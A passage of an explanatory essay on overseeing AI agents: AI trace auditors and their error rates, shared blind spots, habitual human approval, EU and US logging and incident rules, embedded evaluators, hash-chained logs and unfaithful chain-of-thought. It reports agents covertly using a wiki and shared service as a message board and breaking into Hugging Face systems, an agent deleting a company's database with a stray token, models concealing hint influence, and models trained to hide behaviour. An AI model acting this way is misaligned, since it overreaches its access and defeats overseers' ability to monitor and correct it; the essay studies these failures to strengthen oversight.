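In the middle row, people read 5,750 traces instead of 100,000, and a flagged trace is 14 times as likely as a random one to contain misconduct. People can therefore oversee far more work, but they never see 200 of the cases. Hall and Thompson similarly consider AI auditors very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet good enough where people need to catch almost every case.

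Even the estimate needs care. If an auditor knows both error rates, then

share with misconduct = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With 5.75% of traces flagged, the estimated rate of misconduct is 1%. But if the false alarm rate on new traces is really 4%, the estimate should be 2.3%. When misconduct is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can more than double the estimate.

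Open-ended investigations are harder. *How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce a human report on OpenAI agents that had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. The models received the wiki's logs and had up to two hours to write a report. A grading model compared each report with 38 findings from the original and also scored how well the summary told the main story. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 51.5%, although it sometimes refused and handed over to Opus 4.8 partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 48.6% with two hours and 29% with ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it chose less important facts for a report of at most 3,000 words. The low scores partly reflect differences of judgement about what to report, but an investigator who relied on one such report would still miss much of the story.

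### False alarms and disputed labels

An AI reader's verdict can also depend on how an agent describes its own work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. Half the recommendations were correct and half broke one criterion. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible. The researchers varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its answer, from no account to a long one with false assurances that the assistant had checked its work. They wrote these accounts from templates, so the accounts resemble an agent's report on itself more than a real trace.

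Despite the assurances, the AI overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But the detailed accounts made some models reject more sound work. Across all five models, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the detailed ones. They rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next but changed much less for two Claude Opus models.

Chen and colleagues separate two quantities that an accuracy score mixes together. If H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

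d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

d′ measures how well an overseer tells bad work from good, and c measures how readily it rejects work of any quality. With more detailed accounts, d′ stayed near 2.5 while c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, so the overseers rejected more work but were no better at telling bad from good. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, total mistakes rose from 202 to 300. The detailed account would be worth using only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

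Some overseers saw reviews without knowing which restaurant each one described. Labeling each review with the restaurant's name reduced the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds, which is an argument for recording where evidence came from. In the three open-weight models, however, false alarms still rose as the accounts claimed more thorough checking. The study covers restaurant choices with visible errors, so it doesn't show whether a polished account would hide a subtler mistake.

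Many organisations label traces with simple rules instead of a model, for instance to count how often an agent checked its work. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) compared such rules with human labels, using traces from agents that were given arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. The rule for whether the final answer was correct matched the human label in all 67 cases compared. The rule for whether the agent had verified a result matched in 67 of 81, but most traces contained no verification, so a rule that always answered "no" would also have done well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29.

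In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the rule gave too much credit. It counted any repeated calculator call as a check, including repeats by an agent stuck in a loop. Agents also sometimes replaced a wrong number with the right one without a second call or any comment, which the rule could not detect.

People did not provide a firm standard either. Two annotators labelled 40 random traces without seeing the automatic labels, and their agreement on verification had a kappa of 0.29. A dashboard showing that agents verified 30% of their results may therefore use a label that two careful people would apply differently. Narrower questions, such as whether the agent ran the same calculation again and then changed its answer, are easier for both people and software to answer.

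### The problem of shared blind spots

A more general objection is that the model doing the work and the model checking it may make the same mistakes, because they may have learned from similar text and have similar gaps in what they know. Catalini and colleagues include a correlation penalty in their economic argument: the more the checker's errors overlap with the agent's, the less AI checking is worth. A firm that ignores the overlap will overestimate how much work it has verified.

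The same arithmetic limits the value of adding checkers. If two checkers each miss a share q of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (rho), the share that both miss is

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, and at a correlation of 1 the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

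Measurements of this overlap are limited, but the study of the German wiki offers some evidence. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. To test whether this was loyalty to OpenAI, the researchers replaced its name and other clues in the logs to point to Anthropic instead. OpenAI's models still tended to miss the explanation. This looks more like a shared weakness than a cover-up, though the researchers put the chance of a cover-up at about 5%. Either way, a team using several OpenAI models could have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

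Models from different companies can share weaknesses too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, detailed accounts made open-weight models from MiniMax, Google and Alibaba more likely to reject sound work. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled an agent's permission as excessive only if two models from different vendors agreed that the agent did not need it. They warn that such agreement can reflect preferences the models share. Either model, if tested, would also have caught every excessive permission because its own judgement had helped to set the labels, so they tested a third model.

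Errors overlap much less between very different kinds of reader. On AFTraj, Xu and Gao's word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 each found the faulty step in 82 of 163 failures, but both found it in only 36. If their successes were unrelated, we would expect both to find it in about 41. At least one was right in 128 cases (79%), but in 92 of those only one was right, so someone still has to decide which to believe.

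### Checking the AI readers

One reply to the objection is to check the work with a different model from the one that did it. The wiki study supports this, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 raised the explanation that OpenAI's models tended to miss. But refusals narrow the choice of models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs in Hall and Thompson's test, and Fable 5.1 refused every request in the wiki study. A company that relies on a second vendor needs to know in advance whether that vendor's model will read records of misconduct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also cautions that combining several automated readers does not by itself make attribution reliable.

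Chen and colleagues also suggest splitting the review between two models. One judges the output without seeing the agent's account of it, and the other checks the account, so that a long list of claimed checks doesn't influence the verdict on the output.

An organisation can measure what readers miss by adding traces with known faults to the normal supply and counting how many the reader finds. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a version of this called an auditing game, in which one team builds a model with a known flaw and auditors try to discover it. Anthropic's AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to admit to it when asked. These exercises test auditors who can question a model, whereas an AI reader has only the record.

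Planted errors are hard to make realistic, as the results on Who&When Pro illustrate. CatchBench requires each injected fault to match a documented kind of failure, escape trivial detection, and be confirmed as real by people. Altered runs must otherwise look like normal ones, and the labels must not depend on any detector. Zhao and colleagues built two sets of faults, but neither met the full standard, so they did not use them as evidence of how well detectors perform. A reader that catches every planted error may still miss natural ones, although missing an obvious planted error is a clear failure. Sound work with known answers is also useful for measuring the false alarm rate.

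Random human re-checks avoid the problem of realism. People examine a random sample of the traces that the AI reader passed. If they read 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed traces contain an error they would have recognised. These re-checks are a good way to discover a large blind spot that several models share.

Having people read a random sample of the traces that the AI reader passed is a slow way to find rare misconduct. In the earlier example, the AI reader passed 94,250 traces, of which 200 contained misconduct. People would have to read about 1,400 of the passed traces to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those 200, which would take roughly 235 hours at six traces an hour.

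## The case that visibility is not oversight

Random re-checks help only if people read the sampled traces carefully and somebody acts on what they find. Sceptics doubt that organisations can count on either. They argue that people who supervise automation come to approve its work out of habit, so a fuller record mostly gives them more to skim. They also argue that a record changes nothing unless somebody is required to keep it, somebody outside the team is allowed to read it, and somebody is required to act on it.

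### Approval by habit

The attention argument predates today's AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Some of the policies forbid decisions by software alone, some require that officials be able to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from research on how people work with such tools that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to defer to incorrect outputs and often overrule correct ones.

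Green goes further and argues that rules requiring a human check can do harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can assign an official to check it and call the official a safeguard. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and the vendor can both blame the official for a bad decision. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then decide whether the agency may go ahead.

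Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Rare errors also discourage checking. If 2% of an agent's work is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, a reviewer who checks six items an hour will encounter a faulty one about every 83 hours, or once in two working weeks, and reading the items in between will seem unnecessary.

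Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. Their report for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can and can't do, can observe what it is doing, and can control it. Companies tend to build support for these in the wrong order, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done, but a person who can't tell what the agent is doing won't know when to pause it.

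Even a small task can produce a lot to read. In one example, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

Another example fits the sceptics' case less well. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the tolerance and passed. The team found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

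The record was therefore indispensable, but its readers were specialists whose job was to evaluate agents. A biologist who only wanted the answer would probably have stopped at the number. The laboratory's lead researcher also had quick checks, such as a plot in which the traces of a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate. Passi and Singh want monitoring tools to offer a few such cues instead of a scrolling log. But the leg plot can look right even when an agent has shifted every label by one video frame. These vignettes show how oversight fails, but they come from a single laboratory and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

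A record can also leave the human reviewer worse off. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that others shaped, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An audit trail that shows a user clicking "approve" is good evidence against that user, even if the click followed hundreds of others and the screen showed no sign of trouble. The same trail may contain nothing about the manager who set the quota or the company that designed the prompt.

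### Evidence that reaches nobody who can act

The authority argument applies even when somebody notices a problem. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) makes this argument with a case from OpenAI. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's security staff had noticed the agents using a shared software service as a message board and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

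The agents' activity later disrupted the service, and OpenAI took it offline. The people who led that response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. They fixed the vulnerability they had found and tightened access, and the evaluations resumed. The agents then set up a message board again and used it to pass discoveries between tasks.

According to Singh, each team saw a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript might see odd behaviour within one task, a security system might detect suspicious use of a credential, and an infrastructure operator might see a faulty service. More reviewers would not have helped unless somebody combined their findings into a judgement about the whole evaluation. Singh compares the decisions to continue with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger shuttle disaster, in which accepting each technical problem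 made the next one easier to accept.

A simple product illustrates the argument:

failures stopped = r × n × u

Here r is the share of failures that leave a usable record, n is the share of recorded failures that somebody notices in time, and u is the share of noticed failures that reach someone who can stop the work and does. The figures below are invented.

| Change | r | n | u | Failures stopped |
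|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 50% | 12% |
| Record everything | 100% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Give every warning to someone who will act | 80% | 30% | 100% | 24% |
| Keep no records | 0% | – | 100% | 0% |

If most failures already leave a record, an organisation gains more by improving how it responds to warnings than by improving its records. Better records can also raise n, for instance by linking events that separate teams would otherwise see in isolation, so the three shares are not independent.

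Authority was not the only problem in the OpenAI case, because a monitor was also missing. Based on later tests, OpenAI reports that the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning would have warned security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running during the evaluations. However, people did receive the earlier warning about the message board, and the work continued.

Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to assess the findings of research and security staff before work restarts, with the power to withhold approval even after engineers have fixed the faulty service. OpenAI would also have to record its evidence and reasons for any restart, so the remedy includes another record, of a human decision.

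### Duties to keep and use logs

Laws can assign the duties that sceptics find missing, as the EU's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the Act also lists minimum contents for the logs, including the times of use, the database searched and the people who verified a match.

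A regulator can require a provider to hand over logs by making a reasoned request. Under Article 26, deployers who have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

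That answers part of the authority argument but little of the attention argument, because a warning about automation bias does not give a reviewer more time or make errors less rare. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the Act, supports human oversight as a safeguard but argues that the Act's version rests on problematic assumptions about human judgement.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. After the deferral, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database, so a case like PocketOS would probably fall outside these rules even then.

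### Disclosure and the presumption of defect

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies after someone has suffered harm. It covers software, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult with AI systems because the company being sued usually holds the logs.

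Article 9 therefore lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. If the company does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

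The effect on a dispute depends on how much the company expects to gain by withholding its log. Suppose a claim is worth €100,000, and the claimant has a 30% chance of winning without the log and an 80% chance with it.

| Rule | Company's choice | Claimant's chance of winning | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | Withhold | 30% | €30,000 |
| No duty to disclose | Disclose | 80% | €80,000 |
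| Presumption against a company that withholds | Withhold | 90% | €90,000 |
| Presumption against a company that withholds | Disclose | 80% | €80,000 |

Without the duty, the company has a strong incentive to withhold the log and argue about what happened. The presumption makes disclosing the log better for the company than withholding it. Once both sides have read the log, they should also expect similar results at trial, so they have less reason to spend years getting there. If the log cleared the company, the company would volunteer it, and that case would end quickly too.

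This saves more time on reconstructing what happened and establishing its cause than on the rest of the dispute. The parties can still argue about the size of the loss, whether a document is relevant, and how to protect trade secrets. A company might also comply by handing over a million tokens of trace. The Directive lets courts respond to cases like this by requiring evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. Nobody can yet measure how much time the rules will save, because they have not begun to apply.

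The time limits in the Directive and the AI Act also don't match. Under the Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, while the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that lawfully deleted its log in the seventh month may have nothing to hand over. The claimant could still rely on the other presumptions, but would lack the document most likely to settle the dispute.

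PocketOS could not use the Directive, because only natural persons can claim under it and it covers destroyed data only if the data was not used for professional purposes. A person might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a company that lost its booking records would depend on its contracts and on ordinary rules of civil procedure. Passi and Singh therefore advise organisations to demand access to incident logs, retention periods and a right to independent assessment before they adopt an agent. A customer has more bargaining power before adoption than after a deletion.

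### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Reporting laws create a duty to tell an authority that something has gone wrong, without waiting for a lawsuit.

| Law | Who must report | Main deadline | Shorter deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, with the high-risk rules in 2027 and 2028 |
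| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | – | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | – | January 2027 |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline runs from the developer's determination that one has occurred. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may therefore never trigger either deadline. Good monitoring makes the deadline arrive sooner, which gives a company with little sense of duty a reason to monitor less.

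The American laws also cover a narrow range of events. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that wipes out a small company's database does not qualify. New York's law closely follows California's.

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate after a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Without this rule, an engineer could fix the fault in good faith and destroy the best evidence of it.

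### Access by invitation

No law in the table gives independent researchers the right to enter an AI company and read its logs. In 2026, companies began to offer such access voluntarily. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give them employee-level access too.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It said it did this because it cannot publish all safety-relevant information, some of which would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, though the terms differ considerably.

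| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication | What the assessor may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on the redacted material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how that affected the conclusions |
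| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something its staff said |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

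METR's first results under the Anthropic arrangement appeared in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

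METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers learn that informed outsiders doubt part of Anthropic's account, but they have to trust METR's judgement because much of the evidence is missing.

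Voluntary access also gives assessors, even honest ones, a reason to be tactful, because they depend on companies to invite them back. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot covering several companies, METR tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. Singh reports that concern about future invitations also influenced how METR drafted its report on the Hugging Face case.

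In October 2026, METR published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about loss-of-control risks, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. METR's planned work at OpenAI gives an idea of the access needed to assess these risks. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR would examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It would set its own priorities within that run, sample saved versions of the model, and read training traces and monitoring records. Access to the monitoring records matters because an assessor who sees only the alerts can't find what the monitor failed to flag.

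Other proposals focus more on what happens to the findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Singh would also let assessors examine the company's decisions, and protect their access when their conclusions are unwelcome. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

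In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. But none of the terms Transluce lists requires OpenAI to change anything in response.

### Duties need records

People who favour better records can accept most of this and reply that nobody can enforce a duty without evidence of whether a company met it. A regulator can't tell whether a deployer suspended a dangerous system on Monday or Friday if no record shows when it stopped, and a court can't order the disclosure of a log that never existed. Apollo Research (2026) similarly warns that without more access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. That could undermine the aims of the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

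Records also help people work out what the duties should be. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature in one respect, because the companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the underlying evidence stays private, outsiders have only the auditor's opinion, and other researchers can't use the evidence to develop a standard. This is an objection to heavily redacted assessments as much as to having no assessment.

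Passi and Singh do not dispute the need for records, and their advice to organisations includes access to logs and rules on keeping them. The practical disagreement is about what to spend time and money on next. A company that keeps no usable trace of its agents' actions should begin with logging. But OpenAI already had the warning about the message board, and it needed someone who understood the whole situation and had the power to stop the evaluation.

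Green's objection is harder to answer, because it implies that a record of human approval can be worse than none if it lends credibility to a system nobody is really checking. One reply is to use the records to check the overseers as well. If a log shows that a reviewer approved 200 code changes in an eight-hour day, the reviewer spent less than two and a half minutes on each, on average. If it also shows that the reviewer rejected none of them, including several faulty changes the company had planted as a test, the company can no longer present the approvals as a safeguard. This evidence would protect the public only if the company had to collect it and someone outside the company could read it.

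## Whether a record can be trusted

A log can expose careless approvals, but only if its readers have reason to believe it. The company that keeps the log may lose money or reputation because of its contents. Engineers can reliably show that nobody has changed a record since the software wrote it, but it is harder to show that the record was true and complete to begin with.

### Tracing an output back to its sources

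A provenance log is a list of events, each with its own identifier and links to the earlier events it depends on. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that uses six types of event: a source document or dataset, a retrieval of material, a transformation of data, an inference (a model producing an output), a decision, and an attestation, in which a person signs off on an earlier event. The log also records the person, model or software responsible for each event.

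Suppose an agent works out a company's quarterly revenue and a finance manager approves the figure.

| Event | Type | Actor | Content | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source | File-reading tool | Opened the sales file | – |
| 2 | Inference | Model, version 4.1 | "Revenue was $4.2 million" | 1 |
| 3 | Attestation | Finance manager | Approved the figure | 2 |

If the figure turns out to be wrong, an investigator can follow the links back from the approval to the model version and the file. If the file is confidential, the log can hold a hash instead of the file's contents. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing a single character of the data produces a completely different code.

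Other designs record more. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each action eight fields: the action the model proposed, the safety rules that software checked it against, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the versions of its code, and any delegation from another agent. The approval field includes the prompt that the approver saw, which would help a user whose screen showed no sign of trouble when they clicked "approve". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the record to training runs, deployments and waivers, so that an organisation can also reconstruct who authorised a change to the system.

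The fields recorded in a log limit what anyone can learn from it later. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For instance, if a log of the PocketOS deletion left out where the token came from, nobody could tell from it whether the agent had used a credential meant for another task.

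Separate fields also make searching easier. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary text log for the relevant safety check and got 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the dedicated field returned only the correct entry. The researchers planted the failure and chose the queries themselves, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

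### A three-entry chain

To make a log tamper-evident, the software stores in each entry the hash of the entry before it. The designs in Nakrani and *aiAuthZ* (2026) both calculate an entry's hash in roughly this way:

hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, i, content of entry i)

H is a standard function such as SHA-256, and i is the entry's position in the log. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. With invented four-character hashes, the revenue log looks like this:

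| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the sales file | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | "Revenue was $4.2 million" | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Manager approved the figure | 7be2 | 3f68 |

Suppose somebody changes the second entry to $4.9 million. A program that recalculates its hash gets d905 instead of the stored 7be2, so verification fails at entry 2. If the stored hash is also changed to d905, verification fails at entry 3 instead, because that entry still lists 7be2 as entry 2's hash. The chain therefore also protects the manager, whose approval remains tied to the original figure.

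The end of a chain is less secure than the middle, because no later entry confirms the last one. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried changes at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at the first nine positions but not at the last. Hashing the entries together in batches of 100 caught those at the last position too. In a short test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), verification also missed the removal of final entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the revenue example, a log that lost the manager's approval would still verify as a two-entry chain.

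Signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. The software signs the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that content. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records, from weakest to strongest, as none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. But if a company signs its own log with its own key, outsiders still have to trust the company.

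If the company replaced the whole file, the new chain could also pass verification, so somebody else needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than AI agents, to work on timestamping digital documents and to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

The best place for the copy depends on who may dispute the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say a timestamping service or shared log is often cheaper and simpler for two parties who have agreed on an auditor, and they favour a public blockchain when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, and $6,885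 on Ethereum itself.

None of this slows an agent much.

| Source | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Recording one event in a hash chain | 22 microseconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event with all protections (median) | 48 microseconds |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call | 174 microseconds |
| Nian and colleagues | Checking an action before it runs and recording it (median) | 8.3 milliseconds |

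Adding a protected entry took Nakrani 22 microseconds, 93 times as long as adding an unprotected entry to a list, but a model call often takes thousands of times longer than either. Verifying 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also made 2,000 random changes to logs, split equally between edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions, and verification flagged all of them. As Nakrani notes, this result follows from the design of a hash chain, so the test mainly confirms that the code works. Verification presumably caught every deletion because at least one later entry remained in each trial.

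### True entries and missing entries

A chain that matches an outside copy of its latest hash shows that nobody has changed the entries since the copy was made, but not that the entries were true. If the agent misread the sales file and recorded the wrong revenue, the chain preserves the wrong figure. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent's software write false records as an experiment, and its hash chain verified on all 28.

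A valid chain also doesn't show that the software recorded everything. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

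Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log alone could never confirm the firm's claim that the agent sent only approved emails. The log could be identical in a month when the claim was true and a month when the agent also sent an unapproved email that wasn't logged. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both months, so they can't safely declare the claim true. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one confirmed email and a complete list of approvals that doesn't cover it.

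The approval also needs independent evidence. For another email in the example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the server that issues permissions held no approval for that recipient and attachment. The email therefore violated the firm's policy. Neither record could show what the user had understood.

Records also lose events by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the program refused the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 produced records that lacked tool calls. Across five such programs, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. Investigators of the Hugging Face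 break-in also faced gaps in transcripts.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered, because an incomplete record can look orderly. Dai and colleagues gave AI and human readers a mix of unaltered records and records with one entry missing, changed or invented. The AI reader that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

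A far better check was to compare the record with a second log, in which separate software had recorded the messages between the agent program and the model. In one test, it flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 sound ones. However, none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

An independent record helps only with the events it covers. Railway's audit log could confirm that PocketOS's agent deleted the volume, but not that the agent had first searched unrelated files for a token.

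### Written reasoning as evidence

Even a complete, unaltered copy of a model's written reasoning can mislead a reader about why the model acted. Researchers test this by adding a suggested answer to a question and checking whether the model mentions the suggestion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem, the prompt hinted that the answer was 4, and an analysis of a model's internal activity found that the model had worked backwards from 4 to produce an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

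*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports 9,154 trials, run on 11 models in December 2025, that used multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of ordinary trials and in 21.8% of trials where they were told that researchers were logging their reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the models with hundreds of trials, the rate in ordinary trials ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

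Explicitly instructing models to report hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. In a smaller test with no hints, models given this instruction still reported a hint 68.2% of the time. An organisation that orders its agents to disclose every influence may therefore fill its logs with false disclosures.

Mehta's 20.7% covers all ordinary trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to disclose. Mehta also identified mentions of the hint by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a response in which the model said it had found no hint could count as a report of one. That may have inflated the 68.2%.

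The problem also varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys earlier research and reports that written reasoning tends to reflect the model's real process when the model needs that reasoning to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length write more faithful reasoning than others, though it is still far from perfect. A model can copy a suggested multiple-choice answer without working anything out, but an agent debugging a program over fifty steps probably depends more on what it writes.

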